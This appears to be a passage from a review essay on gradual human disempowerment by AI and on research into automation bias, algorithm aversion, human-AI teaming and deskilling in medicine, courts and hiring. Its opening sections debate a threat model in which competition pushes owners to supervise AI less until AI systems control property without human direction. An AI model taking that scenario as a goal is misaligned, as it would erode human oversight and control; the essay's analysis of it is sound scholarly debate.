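The economist Tyler Cowen considers the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen, but rejects it. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he asks when humans were ever in control. He points out that people are already copying DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, for very little money, and expects many owners of AI to hold one another in check. He adds that an individual has always been helpless against a society united against him, but that societies hardly ever unite that way. He expects "checks and balances forever" and sees no reason to think that AI systems around the world would collude against humans.

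Mowshowitz replies that the scenario doesn't involve collusion. AI systems and their owners compete, and whoever supervises least wins. He is right, and spreading AI more widely could therefore strengthen the pressure to supervise less. But Cowen's point about ownership still holds. If ordinary people own the AI, dividends replace much of the income they lose in wages, and firms still have a reason to make what those people want. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were human, though, and could own things. For the comparison to hold, AI systems would have to control property without a human owner directing them. Mowshowitz thinks they will, because owners will find it more efficient to let them act alone, and he suggests adding this to the paper's assumptions.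 It is a large addition, and legislators could try to forbid AI systems from controlling property in this way.

A 2014 study by the American political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page gives some basis for Cowen's opening question. Across 1,779 policy questions, they found that a majority of citizens generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organised interests. If institutions never served people well, people have less to lose to AI. But if votes count for little, people may owe their comfort mainly to being needed, and would suffer more when they no longer were. Yet the citizens in the study were needed throughout the period it covered and still generally lost, which suggests that being needed protects people less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

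### Bottlenecks and resistance

Other critics doubt that institutions will stop needing people soon. Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that the least productive parts of an economy tend to become a larger share of it, and that many of them are run or subsidised by governments and will adopt AI slowly. In May 2026, Fortune quoted his prediction that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs. If he is right, most people will keep the leverage they have because institutions need their work.

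Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The three also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

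Slowness would give people time to respond, but they would still be moving towards a loss of control. The bottlenecks may be where people still have a say. A clinical trial is slow partly because it needs doctors, regulators and volunteers, any of whom can refuse. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions a source of stability that needs serious reform, and would like drug testing to be faster. Anyone who speeds it up will have to decide who can still refuse.

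In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the political movements, conflicts and changes of mind that usually accompany a new technology. People act on what they expect. In a bank run, for example, customers who believe the bank will fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. If people come to expect disempowerment, they may organise against it long before it arrives.

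Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. But they never model resistance that could succeed, although resistance has succeeded before, as when Poland scrapped its profiling scheme. By their own account, resistance is most effective while people are still needed, so Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages. He also warns that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the AI itself does.

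### From the workplace to civilisation

Humans could keep control of a hospital even if its radiologists approved whatever the software told them, because voters could still change the law that governed the hospital and the radiologists could still strike. Humanity could also lose its influence even if every remaining reviewer did an excellent job, because in Kulveit and colleagues' account the danger comes from institutions no longer needing people. Most of the people who were no longer needed would have no job in which to obey an algorithm. Studies of how well people override software, or how fast their skills fade, are therefore weak evidence for or against the larger claim unless several other things are also true.

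- AI has to replace people across most of the economy, so that those who lose one kind of work cannot move to another.
- Institutions have to become less responsive once they no longer need people, even where citizens keep the vote and own shares in the AI.
- Losses in one institution have to spread to others faster than people can repair them.
- Competition has to defeat attempts to hold back, including agreements between states.
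- Reversing the process has to become impossible, and not merely expensive.

Someone who gave each of these a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of all five at 59%. At 70% each it would be 17%, and at 50% each about 3%. Modest disagreements about each step produce a large disagreement about the outcome, which may partly explain why Cowen and Mowshowitz read the same paper and reached such different conclusions.

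## Whether people overrule algorithms, and whether they do it well

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer overrides 80 of the 1,000. If 50 of the overrides fix a mistake, the other 30 turn a right answer into a wrong one, and total errors fall from 100 to 80. If only 20 of them fix a mistake, the other 60 create new ones, and errors rise to 140. The general rule is:

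errors after review = algorithm's errors + overrides − (2 × correct overrides)

Review therefore breaks even when half of the overrides are correct.

The reviewer overrides 8% of decisions in both examples, so we can't tell from the override rate whether review helps. But the rate does limit how many mistakes review can correct. Clerks in Poland's job centres rejected the computer's profile in just under 1 case in 100, so they could have corrected at most one mistake per 100 people. If the computer gave ten people in every 100 the wrong profile, at least nine of those mistakes went uncorrected.

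Reviewing gets harder as the algorithm improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find and more correct answers to spoil. Take a reviewer who spots 60% of an algorithm's mistakes and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct answers:

| Algorithm's errors per 1,000 | Mistakes fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

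The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but cuts errors by 40% in the first and nearly triples them in the last. A reviewer breaks even with an algorithm that is wrong 10% of the time if they are nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the algorithm is wrong 2% of the time, they have to be 49 times as likely. Bainbridge complained that companies ask operators to check a machine the companies consider better than the operators. This ratio explains the difficulty, because it rises as the machine gets more accurate.

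Counting errors also treats every error as equally bad. If a missed tumour does as much harm as five unnecessary follow-up appointments, a radiologist should overrule the software's all-clear whenever the chance of a tumour is more than one in six. These overrides could make patients better off overall even if most of them were wrong.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias includes errors of commission, in which a person acts on a system's wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the system did not flag it.

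Much of the discussion of commission errors in medicine cites a 2023 experiment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. The last column below combines the two rates, weighted for 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

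| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The drop is large, but it does not measure the harm the suggestions did. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with how radiologists do without AI, so some of the radiologists might have misjudged the same mammograms unaided. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The inexperienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions, but they also departed from about a fifth of the right ones. They would have done better by accepting all 40 suggestions,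 which were right 70% of the time.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment from 2025, includes the missing comparison, because its nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the software marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience protected readers completely here but only partly in the mammogram experiment, though 30 readings per group are too few to conclude much from that difference.

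Both experiments asked for a choice between categories, whereas *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied a task with a numerical answer. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. The experts did better overall with the AI, but about 7% of the time, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

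Researchers measure how far people move towards advice with a ratio:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight people give to advice is how far they move from their first estimate towards it, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI suggest 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice from others, while family doctors in a study of AI cancer-risk estimates moved 54% of the way. In a related calculation, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own, and that its influence grew under time pressure. Moving halfway is reasonable when the adviser is about as good as you are and has reached its answer independently. It becomes a bias when people move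 just as far towards advice they could have recognised as wrong.

Errors of omission may be as serious. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader detected 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and its organisers deliberately included many AI errors, but the readers had evidently taken the lack of a warning as evidence that there was no cancer. An override log would not record these mistakes, because the reader and the software agree.

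Training does not reliably prevent these errors. One trial tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language model suggestions that had serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

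People may be no more gullible about machines than about other people. The same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether experimenters attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice. Software errors can still spread further than a colleague's, because they can mislead doctors at every hospital that uses the program rather than in one department.

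### Refusing good advice

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice when they would do better to follow it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would perform, and to stake a bonus on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

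In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Employers could use this finding to get staff to accept a good formula, or to make people comfortable with an algorithm that still determines nearly everything. A reviewer's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that they have any.

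Rejecting an algorithm's correct output can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

An experiment on hiring shows both failures, though people usually cite it for only one. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates had enough mathematical ability for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone, and the rest received recommendations from an AI and were told in advance how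 accurate it was.

| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| About 75% | about 53% | about 75.4% |
| About 85% | about 74% | about 74.4% |
| Over 99% | about 85% | about 84.8% |

Dell'Acqua's explanation is that a better AI makes people pay less attention. In the accompanying mathematical model, a recruiter can accept the AI's signal or check the candidate. Checking takes effort, so the recruiter does it only when the signal leaves enough doubt. A more precise AI leaves doubt less often, so the recruiter checks less. At some levels of precision, the recruiter and AI together make more mistakes than the recruiter and a less precise AI would.

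The evidence for this is mixed. Recruiters with no AI averaged 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% AI spent about as long as recruiters working alone, so they were no less diligent than usual. The two AI groups performed so similarly on yes-or-no decisions that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about half the time. The group with the 75% AI did better on a score that also took account of recruiters' confidence, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

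The model also assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always gets the right answer, but recruiters working alone got more than a quarter of the decisions wrong. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the recruiters with the 85% AI were, if anything, too attentive, since they would have been right 85% of the time by accepting every recommendation. The override figures support him. Recruiters in this group overrode about 26 of every 100 recommendations and scored nearly 11 points below the AI, so roughly 8 of the 26 overrides were correct and 18 were wrong. The recruiters with the near-perfect AI knew that it was right more than 99% of the time and still overrode about 15% of its recommendations, almost always wrongly.

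Collins also notes that recruiters with the better AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, although Ethan Mollick says in his book *Co-Intelligence* that they made worse ones. Collins doubts that the difference between the 75% and 85% groups would replicate, partly because the instructions described the two tools in different words as well as different numbers. For a simple prediction task like this, he would remove the recruiters. That advice fits the experiment, where only mathematical ability counted, better than it fits real hiring.

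### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives evidence on whether the recruiters are typical. It combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences are given as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, so that results from different tasks can be compared. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

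The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
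| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who knows birds can see that the software has confused two species, while someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for spotting the software's mistakes. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the arithmetic, because a reviewer needs to tell the algorithm's right answers from its wrong ones.

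In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the poor average reflects that way of working more than cooperation in general. Only three experiments divided a task in advance and gave the AI the parts it was better at, which is too few to show whether this works. Results were better for creative tasks, such as producing text or an image, than for choosing between options, but there were few creative tasks as well.

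Most of that evidence predates generative AI, so the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, updated it in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, extract the results and combine them. The agents found 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. The researchers caution that other features of those experiments could explain this, and that their checks of the agents' work were small.

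In one trial, doctors gained little from consulting a model that scored much higher on its own. Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors six difficult written cases and let half of them consult GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. According to Sánchez, the typical score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The model's own score was therefore a poor guide to how much it would help these doctors. The trial did not record why they didn't benefit more. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions.

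Other ways of working with AI look more promising. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked with an AI scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher than they did alone. They improved even with a weak model that scored below the typical person, and even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they can't have just copied its answers. In a second dataset, where the AI gave one-way advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. This suggests that a back-and-forth exchange helps people more than one-way advice does. However, the paper defines "synergy" as improvement over the person working alone, which is a lower standard than outperforming both the person and the AI working alone.

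Human and machine judgements can also be combined without anyone overruling the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI models alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes, which cancelled out. The method uses human judgement well, but it reduces the individual doctor's authority. A doctor in such a group contributes a diagnosis but cannot reject the machine's, as they could if it were an ordinary second opinion.

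### Judges with risk scores

Participants in experiments usually know that nothing serious depends on their answers, whereas judges use risk scores in cases that can send people to jail. The New York bail simulation could only estimate what would happen if judges followed an algorithm's ranking, but three studies of American courts looked at what judges did when they received a score or a recommendation.

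In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges began to receive scores predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no solid evidence that reoffending fell, and the judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

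Part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the formula rated as risky largely because of their age. These overrides were poor predictions but may have been the right sentences, because judges have traditionally considered young people less to blame for what they do. The override arithmetic works only if everyone agrees on what counts as an error, and in Virginia the judges were not trying to do quite what the formula was designed to do.

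Other overrides are harder to defend. In 2011, Kentucky passed a law that made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges depart from it. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that judges departed from the default more often for Black defendants rated as moderate risk than for similar white defendants. The strength of judges' response to the law also varied by county, which widened the racial gap further. Discretion lets judges protect unusual defendants from a crude formula, but it can also introduce prejudice that the formula did not contain.

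In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

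This is probably the best evidence on whether officials overrule algorithms well, and it partly supports both sides. Banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions, as believers in deference would predict, but it would also stop other judges from using information the algorithm lacks. Meehl advised experts to keep a record of their exceptions. Such records would help a court identify which judges override well, but an individual judge rarely sees enough outcomes to know whether they are one of them.

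### Screeners in Pennsylvania and clerks in Poland

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment. Staff there answer calls reporting possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. To help them, a program uses public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, it miscalculated some of its inputs and showed staff scores that were too high or too low.

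In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They found that the screeners' decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so the screeners were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

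In Allegheny County, screeners kept using their own judgement, at least in the tool's early years, even though the screen showed a default and disagreeing with it took extra work. Under the absorption argument, these conditions should have worn their judgement down. The screeners could not have known that the program was faulty, but they noticed when a score did not fit the rest of the case because they knew what the caller had told them and could look up the family's history themselves.

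The Polish clerks also had the final say, but they spent most of the interview filling in the program's questionnaire. They often had only an impression, while a screener with a conflicting account of the family could give the supervisor a reason for overruling the algorithm.

The number of refusals may also understate how much the clerks resisted. If a clerk changed a profile by choosing a different answer from the list, the official statistics would have recorded agreement. This could happen wherever staff enter the data an algorithm uses, so researchers who count only formal overrides can mistake resistance for compliance.

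### Why some people resist and others comply

People seem to resist bad advice best when they know something that doesn't come from the algorithm. The screeners had information from the phone call, the bird experts could recognise the species, and the best bail judges had relevant facts that weren't in the score. Experienced doctors already have such knowledge, which fits the results of the medical experiments.

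Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same exercise in 2022. This group followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of the easier trials. The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the comparison group. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested, but this information hardly affected the comparison group.

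Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain why the cadets' trust was better judged, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to follow advice that might be more accurate.

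Advice also differs in how easily people can check it. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, while their reading workload fell by 44%. Such software marks a spot on an image, which the radiologist can then examine. GPT-4 gave its doctors a fluent diagnosis, and checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI helped the radiologists but not the doctors who used GPT-4, though nobody has tested the idea directly.

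The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took even a little extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably. The Allegheny screeners overcame a larger obstacle, but a child's safety was at stake.

People are probably also less likely to overrule an algorithm when they have to make decisions often. A single important proposal prompts them to compare it with what they wanted, while repeated routine requests look much the same. Users of a coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

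Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon a good model after seeing it fail. These results are compatible if people respond more to the mistakes they notice than to the overall error rate. People may then trust a tool with 98% accuracy too much for months, and too little in the week after a conspicuous error.

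Finally, people consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. A judge who releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In a later paper on Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommendations to be lenient made judges more lenient, apart from any effect of the information in the score. This is probably because a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame for a release that goes wrong. Doctors' incentives are less clear, because a doctor could be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for ignoring a right one.

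## Whether relying on AI weakens human skill

People who correct an algorithm well usually have knowledge that did not come from it. If they lose that knowledge through years of accepting its answers, they could still have the authority to override it but be unable to do so sensibly. The absorption argument predicts this, as Bainbridge did for plant operators in 1983. Most direct tests with AI date from 2025 and 2026, and their results conflict, partly because they did not all measure the same thing.

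### Three reasons for doing worse without AI

Suppose a hospital switches off its scan-reading software for a day and three radiologists miss tumours. The most senior could find such tumours before the software arrived but no longer can. The second, a trainee, has always worked with the software and never learned how. The third can still find them but is used to having help and doesn't look hard enough. Only the senior radiologist has lost a skill, so only that case is deskilling, but a test on that one day would give all three the same poor score.

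Losing a skill, failing to acquire one and making less effort each require a different kind of study. To show that experienced people have lost a skill, researchers need to test them without AI before they start using it and again after long use. They also need to follow similar people who never use it, because patients and workloads change too. To show that beginners fail to acquire a skill, researchers can randomly assign them to practise with or without AI and then test everybody unaided, ideally some weeks later. To show reduced effort, researchers need to record how long people spend on a task, or how often they give up, and then test them again when mistakes have consequences. If people perform well again once they have a reason to try, they still had the skill.

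### The colonoscopy dispute

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Detection software marks suspected growths on the live video to help the doctor find them.

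In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software for detecting polyps during colonoscopy, as part of a trial in which it ran only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The share that found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). But the study had no comparison centres, so other changes that winter could have contributed.

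Patients in the later group were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Younger patients have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences partly offset each other. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that other differences between the groups probably remain. One possible source is Poland's suspension of its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The reason for the examination is unknown for 37% of the patients in the study.

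The number of examinations also rose, from 795 before the software to 1,382 after it, counting those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier and more tired doctors may have missed more. The suspension of screening weakens this objection, because the extra examinations filled the time it freed, so the total workload may have risen much less. Osmani's other objection, that three months is a very short time to lose a skill built over decades, is harder to answer. The doctors may simply have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, which might have shown whether the doctors were looking less carefully.

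Critics also point out that the study's other outcomes did not change significantly, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weak for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% nearly matches the proportional fall in the detection rate, but the number varied so much between patients that the study was too small to rule out chance. The result for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous type, is more reassuring, because the doctors found about 0.06 per examination in both periods. The adenomas they missed were probably less serious on average, though advanced adenomas were too rare for a precise comparison.

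The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that chance could explain. Rates fell most at the two centres where they were highest to begin with. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

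Even on days when the software was running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, although this difference could be chance. Such software usually raises detection in trials, so a lower rate on days with and without it suggests a cause that affected both, such as different patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had become worse at working without the software. A trial comparing the two kinds of day at these centres would then show a gain of 2.9 points and overstate the software's benefit. If the same thing happened in earlier trials, they also exaggerated the benefit of AI. But this argument assumes the deskilling that the study set out to establish.

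Two later studies found no such decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a single centre from 2021 to 2023, with detection software in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with the software and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without software, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them, and the learning curves of the others did not change significantly. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Critics also noticed that doctors found roughly twice as many invasive cancers in the group without software. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues attributed this to differences between the patients that their matching had missed. They are probably right, but the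 same differences could affect their result on deskilling.

The other study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), is a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies from November 2021 to June 2025. Each doctor worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more than 1,000. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which doesn't require a laboratory to identify the polyp.

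| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, they did no better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rates did not change significantly in any phase, though three of them ended with lower rates than they had started with and three with higher ones.

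For experienced doctors, this is fairly strong evidence against a large lasting loss. After the software was gone, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls outside that range, although it has a wide interval and the two studies measured slightly different things. But the experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

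The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. Beginners usually improve with practice, and an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ending where they began could mean that the software slowed their learning. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time, but the trial had no group of beginners who trained without AI throughout. Some of the seven also did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14.

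Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, and the Norwegian paper gives a possible explanation for how both could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade after doctors stop using it. In an eye-tracking experiment, doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when detection software was running, which gives some support to the idea that attention is involved. But Okumura's doctors also used the software for some patients and not others throughout the study, and their detection held up.

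*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), a much larger American study, covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the health system for military veterans. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received detection software, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without it. The benefit did not depend on how long ago the doctors had qualified. Unlike the Polish study, this one had comparison sites, but it did not test whether doctors' unaided performance declined. Doctors using the software could find more adenomas even if they were finding fewer on their own. An accompanying editorial warned that the software could act as a crutch for trainees and hide a lack of skill until the software was removed.

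A lasting loss of skill is therefore the least supported explanation of the Polish result. Differences between the patients, regression to the mean and a temporary lapse in attention could each account for part of it. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called it hypothesis-generating and asked for trials designed to settle the question.

### What people learn with AI at hand

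Experiments can assign people to AI at random, which avoids most of these difficulties, but they usually involve beginners or short tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants could consult GPT-5 during the practice problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. These participants then lost access to it without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided.

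| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the people left in the comparison group were probably better at fractions. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone without AI beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

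People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so this isn't deskilling in the strict sense. Lack of practice may explain some of the gap, since the comparison group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by themselves. Lower effort may explain the rest. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by giving up. A nurse or an engineer who would have to answer for a mistake might have tried harder.

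How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group got 65% of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76% right, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups weren't random, but they had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

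Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, gave a similar fractions task to 704 people in Britain and found no clear loss of skill. After ten practice problems, people who'd had an assistant got 62% of the six test problems right, against 65% for people who'd had none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant gave a complete answer only to people who asked for one, and fewer than 40% did. Participants also knew in advance that they would face an unaided test, which gave them a reason to practise. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one in Liu's second experiment.

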